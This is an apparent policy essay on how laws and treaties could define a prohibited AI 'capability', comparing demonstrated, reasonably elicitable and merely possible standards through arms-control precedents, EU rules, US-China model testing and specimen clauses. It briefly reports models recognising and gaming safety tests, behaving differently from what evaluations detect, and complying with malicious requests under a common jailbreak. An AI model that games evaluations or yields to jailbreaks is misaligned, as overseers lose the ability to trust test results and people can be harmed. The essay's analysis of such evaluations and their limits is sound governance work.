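In *Thompson v. Missouri* (1898), the US Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction even though the state had changed its rules after the killing to let juries compare handwriting samples. In *Carmell v. Texas* (2000), the state had dropped a requirement for evidence to support a victim's testimony in certain cases. The court refused to apply that change to earlier offences because it lowered the amount of evidence needed to convict. By the same reasoning, an American prosecutor could use a testing method from 2028 to help prove a crime committed in 2027. But if the law in 2027 required ten recorded successes for a conviction, the legislature couldn't later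 reduce the number to one and apply it to releases from before the change.

### What the September result proves

Whether Heron resembles the stored samples depends on the standard, because each standard makes "having the capability" a different kind of fact.

| Standard | Effect of the September result | Heron had the capability from |
|---|---|---|
| Merely possible | Reveals a fact as old as the model | March |
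| Reasonably elicitable | Reveals a fact that began when the scaffold became available | June |
| Demonstrated | Creates a new fact | September |

Under the merely possible standard, the September result shows that the developer broke the law in March. That finding is not technically retroactive, because both the prohibition and the weights already existed in March. But the ban on retroactive crimes exists largely to give people fair warning. Nobody could have warned the developer about a scaffold that didn't exist yet, so criminal penalties under this standard would be hard to defend.

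Under the demonstrated standard, whoever controls the testing also controls when a system legally crosses the threshold. A government that wanted to avoid breaching a treaty could delay the test.

Under the reasonably elicitable standard, a court must ask whether the method was available to the reference actor at the assessment date, much as a patent examiner asks what skilled people knew at the filing date. If the hobbyist had published the scaffold in February, the September test would be good evidence of a breach in March, even though nobody had tried the scaffold on Heron by then. A larger token budget will often count as available from the start. A developer that stopped its tests at 2 million tokens could hardly call a longer, $10 run a later method if software for managing such runs was already public.

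### Retesting with the old methods

If the parties disagree about what the old methods could have achieved, they can rerun them. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) show in *Elicitation or Expansion?* why one attempt per task isn't enough. They compared old and new scaffolds around the same models, giving each scaffold many attempts at every task.

In one test, LawBench, the model predicts which criminal charges fit a set of facts. The new scaffold raised the average success rate per attempt by about 25 points. About 21 of those points came from tasks that the old scaffold had already solved at least once in 64 attempts, so most of the gain came from solving those tasks more reliably. An attacker with the old scaffold could have got the same answers by trying repeatedly, if they could recognise a right answer.

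A question about the producer of the film *Blow Out* gave a very different result. The old scaffold never found the page it needed in 128 attempts, because it used its second search to repeat the question. The new scaffold searched for a name it had just found. It reached the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. By the calculation used earlier for failed trials, 128 failures put the old scaffold's success rate below about 2.3%.

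A court should be much more willing to backdate a capability that resembles the LawBench result. Even then, the outcome depends on the success rate the statute requires and what it counts as an attempt. If the law requires success in half of all attempts, and the old scaffold succeeded in 5 out of 64, the model didn't meet the threshold until the better scaffold arrived. If the law counts a whole project of 64 attempts as one try, the model may have met it from the beginning.

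### Releasing a model and making it available

Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a completed act is a breach only when it happens, even if its effects last for years, while a continuing act, such as unlawfully detaining someone, is a breach for as long as it lasts. The state must stop a continuing breach as well as repair the damage.

The choice of verb in a prohibition can therefore decide Heron's case. Suppose the law uses the reasonably elicitable standard and bans "releasing" a model with the capability. The developer released Heron in March, when it was below the threshold, so the ban never applies to it. If the law instead bans "making available" such a model, it covers the hosted service from June onwards. Leaving open weights on a download page is probably a continuing act, while the copies on other people's computers are lasting effects of an earlier one.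 A drafter who wants the law to cover later findings should use "making available" or list both verbs.

Article 15 covers a series of acts that are unlawful only when taken together. It could apply to the 14 small releases that gradually brought elicitation costs within an attacker's budget. The breach would occur with the release that completed the series and would extend back to the first release made while the obligation was in force. But Article 15 would apply only if the treaty prohibited the combined increase in risk, rather than assessing each release separately.

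### Words and duties that change over time

A treaty can also come to cover more without an amendment. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate Nicaragua's San Juan River "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that this meant carrying goods. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) read the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce" and held that commerce now included carrying tourists. When states use a generic term in a treaty meant to last indefinitely, the court presumes they intended the term's meaning to develop.

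"Capability", "state of the art" and "reasonable resources" are generic terms. A treaty signed in 2027 that used them without dates might well cover a model in 2030 that it would not have covered at first. That would often be desirable, because the treaty would not be tied to the testing methods of 2027. But a state that had agreed to a narrow ban could fairly complain if the ban kept expanding. The parties can avoid this dispute by specifying which terms are updated over time. They might include whatever methods are available at the assessment date but keep the reference actor's budget fixed until they vote to change it.

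Treaties bind governments, and a government usually isn't responsible for everything a company does. Many treaties instead require due diligence, meaning that the state must make a serious effort to prevent harm. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described due diligence as variable, because measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate as scientific or technological knowledge improves, and riskier activities require more care. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ also treated the standard as demanding and dependent on current science, and added that states must actively seek the information they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm.

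A government that cleared Heron in March after thorough testing would have met such a duty, even though the model later crossed the threshold. From June its legal position would steadily weaken, because a government that has to look for relevant knowledge should try a widely discussed scaffold on the leading models fairly soon after it appears. By September the government would certainly have to act. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), a genocide case, the ICJ similarly held that a state's duty to act begins when it learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it.

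If the treaty instead required each state to ensure that no prohibited model was available in its territory, careful testing would be no defence. The state would be in breach from June, whatever it knew. Governments are unlikely to accept that for models they have already cleared unless the treaty also gives them time to respond.

### Europe's procedure for late discoveries

The EU's Code of Practice gives providers time to respond. Under Measure 7.6, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, a provider must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. One possible ground is a development that "materially improve[s] the state of the art of model evaluation methods". Others include access to additional tools, an increase in computing time and a serious incident involving a similar model.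 The hobbyist's scaffold could therefore trigger an update for Heron in June, before anyone had tried it on Heron. The provider would have to repeat its full risk assessment, except for any parts that were still sound.

The Code requires the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after the provider becomes aware of the problem, which could reward a provider for staying unaware. Measure 3.5 reduces that incentive by requiring providers to monitor their models after release. Providers must normally give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

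A provider must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't changed, but Measure 7.6 lists new tools and extra computing time as ways they can change. A provider would therefore have a weak case for claiming the exemption for Heron because the weights are the same. A statute that borrowed the exemption should state explicitly that a model's capabilities can change even if its weights don't.

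A separate six-month rule applies when one model's clearance depends on another's. The Code excuses a provider from some duties if a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". If the reference model loses that status because of a later finding, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. This rule is valuable because, as Esakkiraja and colleagues found, a scaffold that works on one model will often work on similar ones. Its weakness is that models already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025, which were tested with the oldest methods, can serve as references without the full assessment if the provider knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds for concern.

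Six months is reasonable for designing and running new tests, but it is a long time to leave a dangerous service unchanged. Measure 4.2 of the Code partly deals with this. A provider that can no longer consider a model's risks acceptable, or can foresee that it soon won't, must respond, where necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. But the provider itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, so a law with a real prohibition would need to let the regulator judge that too.

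### Duties from the date of notice

A law can backdate the classification without backdating every duty. Heron had the capability from June under the reasonably elicitable standard, and that date might matter to someone harmed in July. But the developer can't act on a finding it doesn't know about. Its duty to restrict Heron should begin when it receives notice of the result from the regulator, a researcher or its own staff. Publishing confirmed findings in an official register would give every developer notice on the same day. Fines for the period before notice should depend on fault, as liability did in *Roe*.

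The grace period should depend on how quickly the developer can act. A developer that hosts its model can block the dangerous use or suspend some customers within days, then take several weeks to retest. The Code allows two days to report that a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It sets no comparable deadline in days for a laboratory finding that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A statute should set one, because the best time to respond is before anyone is hurt. Hospitals and other customers may need longer to replace the model, and the regulator could let them keep a restricted version in the meantime.

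A developer can't recall every copy of an open-weight model, but it can remove its own files, ask hosting sites to remove theirs and warn the organisations criminals are most likely to attack.

Regular retests would catch some problems before an outsider does. If a model's elicitation cost is C, the reference actor's budget is B and costs halve every h months, the model will stay outside the actor's reach for about

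T = h × log₂(C/B) months

When Heron was released, eliciting the ability cost $2 million, four times the actor's $500,000 budget. If costs halved every six months, Heron would have stayed below the threshold for a year. On the same assumption, a regulator that wanted a clearance to last six months could grant it only if testers had spent $1 million, twice the actor's budget, without eliciting the ability. Such a test offers some protection against gradual progress, but much less against a sudden jump. Heron crossed the threshold in three months, and Poetiq announced its results two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

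The regulator should therefore also order a retest whenever somebody publishes a major new method, and shorten the clearance if a model's results were still improving when the testers ran out of budget. In hacking tests, results are often still improving at that point. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that their performance did not plateau as they received more computing time.

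Finally, the law should limit how long a developer can face penalties for an old release. Anti-doping authorities have ten years to bring a case, but a blood sample, unlike an AI model, doesn't gain new ways to fail a test. A shorter limit, perhaps five years, would eventually free developers from the risk of penalties for old models. It should apply only to penalties, because a model that can shut down a hospital remains dangerous however long ago it was released.

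## Which standard rival states could verify and accept

The Heron law assumes a regulator that can demand records and a court that can order another test. A treaty between the United States and China would probably have neither. Each government would judge the other's models for itself, and would expect the other to cheat if cheating were easy. The table compares the definitions of capability on four questions a suspicious negotiator would ask. It also includes a limit on training compute, the main alternative to a capability test.

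| Definition | Can we check the other side? | Could it accuse us falsely? | What must we reveal? | Does it reward not testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Only if we see its tests or run its models | Rarely, if we can repeat the test | Test records | Yes |
| Reasonably elicitable | Only with access to its models | Yes, for models near the threshold | Models and some methods | Much less |
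| Merely possible | Roughly, from the model's size | It could accuse us truthfully at any time | The size of our models | No |
| Compute limit | Mostly, by inspecting chips and data centres | Rarely, for large training runs | Where our chips are and what they do | No |

A demonstrated capability is the easiest to prove. The accuser shares the scaffold and settings it used, and the accused government can rerun the test to expose a false accusation. But a government that never tests its models, or tests them in secret, gives its rival no evidence. A company has the same incentive to avoid testing, but a government can also order its own testing institute to stop.

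Under the reasonably elicitable standard, honest experts could disagree for a long time about whether a model qualifies. Suppose each side can estimate elicitation cost only to within a factor of three, and the reference actor has $500,000 to spend. Any model with a true cost between about $167,000 and $1.5 million is open to dispute. If costs halve every six months, a model takes about 19 months to pass through that range. Each government would probably choose a high estimate of the cost for its own models and a low one for its rival's.

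A standard of merely possible capability amounts to a test of size, so both countries would be in breach on the first day, and each could accuse the other whenever that was politically convenient.

### The treaty that banned a capability

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over missile defence. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side only small defences against long-range "strategic" missiles, since larger ones might have set off a race to build more missiles. It didn't limit defences against aircraft or shorter-range missiles. To stop either side from turning those into a disguised ABM system, Article VI forbade giving them "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", even if those capabilities were never demonstrated, and also forbade testing them "in an ABM mode".

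The ABM Treaty defined neither "strategic" nor "tested in an ABM mode", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The United States announced its own definition of testing when it signed. In 1973 and 1974 American monitors saw a Soviet air-defence radar tracking strategic missiles in flight. The Soviet Union denied any test in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty allowed radars for range safety and instrumentation. The activity stopped after the Americans raised it. In 1978 the two governments agreed on classified criteria for such tests.

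The Pentagon also used a rough screening rule known as the "Foster Box". Officials looked more closely at any test that involved a target faster than 2 kilometres per second or an interception above 40 kilometres, but they didn't automatically treat it as a test in an ABM mode.

The argument over latent ability peaked in the 1990s, when the United States was developing better defences against regional missiles. Some of these defences might, in theory, have worked against strategic missiles too. The United States proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM weapon only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target faster than 5 kilometres per second; strategic missiles reach at least 7. Russia rejected this standard because it believed the American systems might threaten its missiles even if nobody had tested them that way. It wanted to limit both targets and interceptors to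 3 kilometres per second. That would have allowed the US Army's main system, at about 2.8, but ruled out two Navy designs that flew faster than 4.

In May 1995 the two presidents agreed that regional defences must not pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces, as opposed to a theoretical one. This middle position is close to the reasonably elicitable standard, but it didn't settle which threats were realistic, and the negotiators went back to arguing about speeds.

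They reached a settlement in September 1997. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), both sides would "deem" a system to lack the forbidden capability if its tests stayed within three limits:

- The interceptor flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second.
- The target flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second.
- The target's range was no more than 3,500 kilometres.

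A system within these limits might still have been able to hit a strategic missile, but neither side could treat it as a breach. Under an attached understanding, a missile tested "even once" against a ballistic target would count as an interceptor in all its launches.

For faster interceptors, a second agreement set the same limits on targets and banned basing interceptors in space. The Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997) records that the presidents had also agreed to exchange detailed information each year about their plans. But each country would still decide for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty, so the dispute about latent ability remained open for the systems that worried Russia most. The 1997 agreements never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002, so they were never tested in practice.

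The country with the better technology wanted to count only demonstrated ability, partly because it controlled its own tests, while its rival wanted to count latent ability. They made progress by replacing "capability" with speeds and ranges that both could measure. AI models have no equally good substitute measure, since a model's test score depends on the scaffold and the token budget.

A ban on testing would also work badly for AI. The ABM Treaty's ban on tests probably held back the capability itself, because armed forces are reluctant to rely on an interceptor that nobody has fired at a realistic target. But an attacker can test an AI model privately for a few dollars, so a ban would mostly stop the safety institutes from testing.

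### Explosions, plutonium and chlorine

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions but lets countries keep their warheads and designs. Its planned network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories looks for tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles, and it detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The treaty has never entered into force. It also doesn't define "explosion", and American officials have accused Russia and China of tests too small for the network to detect reliably. A successful AI hacking trial inside a data centre is far harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test, because it produces no tremors or radioactive particles. A treaty based on demonstrated capability would therefore need shared records or inspectors in place of monitoring stations.

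The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 permits a great deal of latent ability. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium and plenty of skilled engineers, and it complies with the treaty because it hasn't made a weapon and lets inspectors account for the material. The inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimate how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into bomb parts. The estimates range from about 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal to 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to check a material more often if it can be converted faster.

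This "conversion time" is a lot like elicitation cost, and the inspection schedule would suit AI models. Inspectors could retest a model every month if its elicitation cost is just beyond the reference actor's means, and retest Gannet, the weather model, once a year. But they would have to update their estimates of elicitation cost constantly, whereas the time needed to work plutonium metal has barely changed in decades.

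The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals unless a country intends them for permitted purposes and their "types and quantities" fit those purposes. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but illegal as a weapon. A country that holds far more of a chemical than it needs for permitted uses would be expected to explain why. Purpose is a sensible test for a hosted model, because customers leave records of what they use it for. It is nearly useless for published weights, because a hospital's security team and the criminals attacking the hospital can use the same file.

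### American tests of Chinese models

The United States has already begun testing Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published its first evaluation of them in September 2025, comparing three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

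CAISI needed no permission for most of its later work, because the weights were public. To test DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results, and it chose its benchmarks before seeing any scores. It then estimated each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ from the pattern of successes, on the assumption that the chance of success is

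p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

On CAISI's scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at three to six months, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes.

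Part of the disagreement comes from tests that only one side can see. V4 Pro looked closer to the leading models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's, some of which are private. Similarly, the Chinese company Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Keeping tests private is good science because developers can't train their models on the answers, but the results would be poor evidence against a foreign government that couldn't examine the questions.

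These evaluations were also designed much more to rank models than to find the limits of any one of them. CAISI gave V4 Pro up to 1 million weighted tokens on its hacking challenges, a small fraction of what models have needed to finish The Last Ones. It left GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals in place. It used a prompt supplied by Z.ai on mathematics tests, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) acknowledges that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because the testers made no special effort to elicit their capabilities.

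A treaty would change testers' incentives. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and proof that "American AI dominates". An agency that wants to show its rival is behind has little reason to elicit the full capability of the rival's models. It would have a strong reason to do so if a high score meant that China had broken a treaty.

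The results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 show how much would then depend on the treaty's wording. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two strongest closed models had managed 6 and 7. A treaty that set the threshold at one success would prohibit all three models, while one that set it at success in half of all attempts would prohibit only the two closed models. American and Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to prefer different versions.

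Small differences in scores would matter too. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on ExploitBench on 8 July, and the joint assessment two weeks later gave it 24%. A three-point difference matters little in a ranking, but it would determine whether the model crossed a threshold of 22%.

### How China has responded

The Chinese government has replied most sharply in public to a different accusation, that Chinese companies copied American models' abilities by training on their answers, which is called distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected that claim over Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). When American intelligence agencies repeated the accusation in September, a foreign ministry spokesperson told Washington to stop its "unfounded accusations and smears", according to The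 Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Neither reply disputes CAISI's scores, but both suggest how Beijing would respond to a finding that a Chinese model was illegal.

Some Chinese commentators already see American security assessments as a pretext. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) translates an American think tank's report urging the Commerce Department to assess each major Chinese model within 72 hours of release. In their introduction, the Chinese editors argue that invoking such security threats ultimately serves to lobby for suppressing China. An assessor could run existing benchmarks in 72 hours, but that is far too short for serious elicitation.

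American suspicion is just as strong. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That worry has some basis, but it applies to American models too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. If a passed test doesn't reassure the other side, a treaty that relies on tests will need inspectors from both countries to run them together.

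### The word "capability" in Chinese and international texts

Chinese and Western researchers use fairly similar language about dangerous abilities. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. It covers where a model will run, who might cause harm and what ability they would need. Because it specifies who might cause harm, it is close to the reasonably elicitable standard, although it sets no budget for that person. When the laboratory tested leading models against the framework, it found none over a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed a yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested their own models by asking whether they can rule out that a threshold has been crossed.

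The government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, is broader and vaguer. It warns that AI could help terrorists obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Two of the three criteria concern use rather than capability, and the framework doesn't specify how hard anyone must try to elicit a capability. Because it is official guidance, it is a better indication of what Beijing might sign than the Shanghai framework, but it doesn't settle which of the three standards to use.

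The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people and organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Its examples include a ban on systems "capable of" copying or greatly improving themselves without human permission. It doesn't define "capable", which is reasonable for an appeal meant to attract many signatures, but a treaty that copied the phrase would leave every dispute about Heron unresolved.

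A draft treaty published by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 avoids the word "capability" almost entirely. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. It also restricts research that would make training more efficient, so that these fixed limits stay useful. The limit on further training is too high to prevent elicitation on its own. Kestrel needs only 5 × 10²² FLOP of further training to do its prohibited task, half of what the limit allows, so a treaty like this also has to control the dangerous models that already exist.

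### Official positions in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not yet about definitions. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. The White House had adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. A drafter should avoid the term, since a ban on "super intelligence" could apply to systems far beyond human ability or to an ordinary chatbot.

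The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). President Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he didn't define the term. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same meetings Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

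The most specific commitment concerns the use of AI in war. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, this restricts what a country does with a technology rather than its abilities. Such promises are easier to make because neither side has to give up a model or open a data centre, but they are very hard to check.

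Bessent added that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But in August the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That suggests that a Chinese developer can accept a capability threshold, though a two-week delay is much less restrictive than a ban.

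### Three answers and their costs

People who favour the demonstrated standard argue that a treaty should prohibit only what one side can prove to the other. But this standard rewards a country for not testing. In the missile talks it favoured the leader, the United States, which could decline to test its interceptors against fast targets. With AI it may put the leader at a disadvantage, because American companies and their British and American government testers publish successful attacks in detail, so most of the evidence available today would count against American models. The United States would accept the standard only if China tested its own models as thoroughly and shared the results.

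Supporters of a reasonable-actor standard with joint testing would set a budget and have a team from both countries try to elicit the capability from each country's models. This addresses the incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities, and it measures the danger more directly than compute does. But inspectors would need access to closed models, and each side would hold back its best elicitation methods. The burden would also be uneven at first. American testers can already download most leading Chinese models, while Chinese testers can't download the leading American ones, so the United States would have to grant more access. China would have to stop publishing the weights of models near the threshold, and its companies have built much of their influence abroad on open weights.

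The case for compute is that inspectors can count chips. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 manages in training, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 chips about 29 days. A data centre of that size is difficult to hide. But at Epoch AI's estimated rate of efficiency gains, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after two years, and 10 chips could after four. Supporters of compute limits must therefore accept either a limit that keeps falling, with more intrusive inspections each time, or controls on research like those in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. They must also accept a ban on many harmless models.

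| Answer | What the United States concedes | What China concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability | Its openness about tests becomes evidence against it | It must test and report as openly as its rival |
| Reasonable actor with joint tests | Inspectors reach its closed models | It stops publishing weights near the threshold |
| Compute limit | It gives up much of its advantage in chips | Inspectors count its domestic chips |

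A compute limit looks hard to agree on at the moment because the United States and China are already in dispute over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that big disagreements over AI chips and export controls remain, and the United States tightened its restrictions just before the November summit. Beijing could easily suspect that American inspectors counting its chips were gathering information for the next round of export controls.

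A narrow version of the second answer seems the most promising. As in 1997, the two sides could leave "capability" undefined and agree on a test with a fixed budget, a published scaffold and a required success rate. Both would treat a model that failed the test as below the threshold until the next scheduled test, while one confirmed pass would place every copy of a model above it. Both governments would know that some models below the threshold could do more than the test showed, just as Russia knew that a slow interceptor might hit a strategic missile. They would also have to replace the test much more often than missile negotiators revised their speed limits. They could sensibly try this through the incident channel they agreed in September, using a model whose weights are already public, since neither side would have to reveal anything new about its own models.

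## Drafting the clause and judging a disputed model

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with a "range capability" of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Article VII of their treaty, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), used demonstrated ability to measure the range of new ballistic missiles and latent ability for new cruise missiles. The range of a new type of ballistic missile was the farthest it had flown in a test. The range of a new cruise missile was the farthest it could fly in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel, even if nobody had flown it that far. The cruise-missile rule still fell well short of the merely possible standard, because "standard design mode" did not allow for a bigger fuel tank.

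The cruise-missile rule still led to a bitter dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the United States determined that a Russian cruise missile met the definition, which made every missile of that type illegal. Russia denied it. The treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Careful wording had reduced the argument to a question of fact, but the two sides had no agreed way to settle it.

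### Three short clauses

All the figures in the clauses below are invented, as are the model Avocet and its test results.

- **Demonstrated:** No one may make available an AI model that has succeeded in at least 50% of attempts at a task in Schedule 1, in a recorded test of at least 100 attempts.
- **Reasonably elicitable:** No one may make available an AI model that the reference actor could get to succeed in at least 50% of attempts at a task in Schedule 1, using methods available on the assessment date.
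- **Merely possible:** No one may make available an AI model that anyone could get to succeed in at least 50% of attempts at a task in Schedule 1, by any means and at any cost.

The demonstrated clause is nearly complete, but it rewards developers for not testing. The START I arms treaty of 1991 suggests a partial remedy. In the text that Equipo Nizkor reproduces, a new type of missile counts as carrying the most warheads anyone has tested it with, but for some designs the number can't fall below a set minimum. An AI law could similarly treat an untested model as having the same prohibited capabilities as the closest tested model until its developer tests it.

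The "merely possible" clause needs no further definitions, but the "reasonably elicitable" clause can't work until somebody defines the actor, the methods and the date.

American rules on child-resistant packaging are a good model for the clause. The eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging* defines it as packaging that is "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time. The definition doesn't require that no child can open it, which rules out a merely possible standard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) then replaces "significantly difficult" with a test. Fifty children aged 42 to 51 months get five minutes with the package. A tester shows any who failed how to open it, tells them they can use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. The package passes if no more than three children open it in the first five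 minutes and no more than five in all ten. It fails if at least 11 open it in the first five minutes or at least 15 in all ten. If the result falls in between, testers repeat the test with another group of 50, up to a total of 200 children.

### A fuller clause

1. **Task and success.** A model has a prohibited capability if the reference actor would more likely than not get it to succeed in at least 50% of attempts at a task in Schedule 1. An attempt is one run from the starting conditions in the Schedule, with no human help and no more than $100 of computing.
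2. **Reference actor.** The actor is a team of five specialists in network security and machine learning, working full time for three months. It has $100,000 for computing, data and outside help, not counting wages. It has the same access as customers, with all safeguards off. Schedule 2 defines a better-resourced actor for models whose weights the provider publishes.
3. **Admissible methods.** The actor can use any method that was public or on sale by the assessment date, or that it could have worked out by then. This includes prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and trial and error. A method doesn't count if it works equally well with the control model in Schedule 1.
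4. **Assessment date.** The test applies on every day that the provider makes the model available.
5. **Testing.** Before release, the provider must test the model with a team that matches the reference actor. The team must file its plan with the regulator before it starts and keep complete logs. The regulator may appoint an independent team at any time.
6. **Burden of proof.** The provider must show that the reference actor would more likely than not fail. A provider that refuses an independent test without good reason can't rely on its own results.
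7. **Later findings.** A finding applies to every copy of the model, from the first day on which the reference actor had the method. The provider must restrict the model within seven days of notice. It pays no fine for the period before notice if it tested with reasonable care.

### What goes wrong without each part

The definition of an attempt matters as much as the percentage. If a model succeeds in 35% of independent runs, it has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in two runs. A regulator who counted two runs as one attempt could put that model over the threshold without improving the elicitation.

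A clause without a reference actor leaves the court to guess how much effort is reasonable. European privacy law has a similar problem, because it treats data as anonymous only if nobody could identify the people in it by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued draft guidance on this phrase in July. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) list cost, time, available technology and foreseeable developments among the relevant factors. In one example, a company can't identify people itself but could easily hire someone who can, so it has the means. The specimen clause includes outside help for the same reason.

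Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, tests anonymisation against a "motivated intruder", whom *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes as reasonably competent and able to use the internet, libraries and AI chatbots. Regulators already have to apply this kind of test to AI, because the EDPB (2024) considers a model anonymous only if outsiders are very unlikely to extract personal data from it by such means. But neither regulator specifies the intruder's budget, and a developer facing a ban needs more certainty than "reasonably competent" provides.

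If the clause doesn't define admissible methods, developers will argue that the most effective ones shouldn't count. A developer might point out that its terms of service forbid hacking. The EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as a legal barrier, though it generally assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence that they won't. A law against misuse should drop that assumption, because the actor it uses as its reference is planning a crime. A developer might also argue that nobody would spend three months on its model. The EDPB cautions against relying on lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change.

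Testers should also start with the best public methods, so that the result doesn't depend on whether five engineers happen to find a scaffold published last month. The packaging test likewise doesn't depend on whether a child thinks of using their teeth.

Without an assessment date, the developer will treat its first clearance as permanent, and the regulator will treat every later success in eliciting the capability as proof that the original release was illegal. The specimen clause avoids both problems by applying the test every day. Similarly, under European privacy law, anonymous data counts as personal again if better techniques make it possible to identify people in it.

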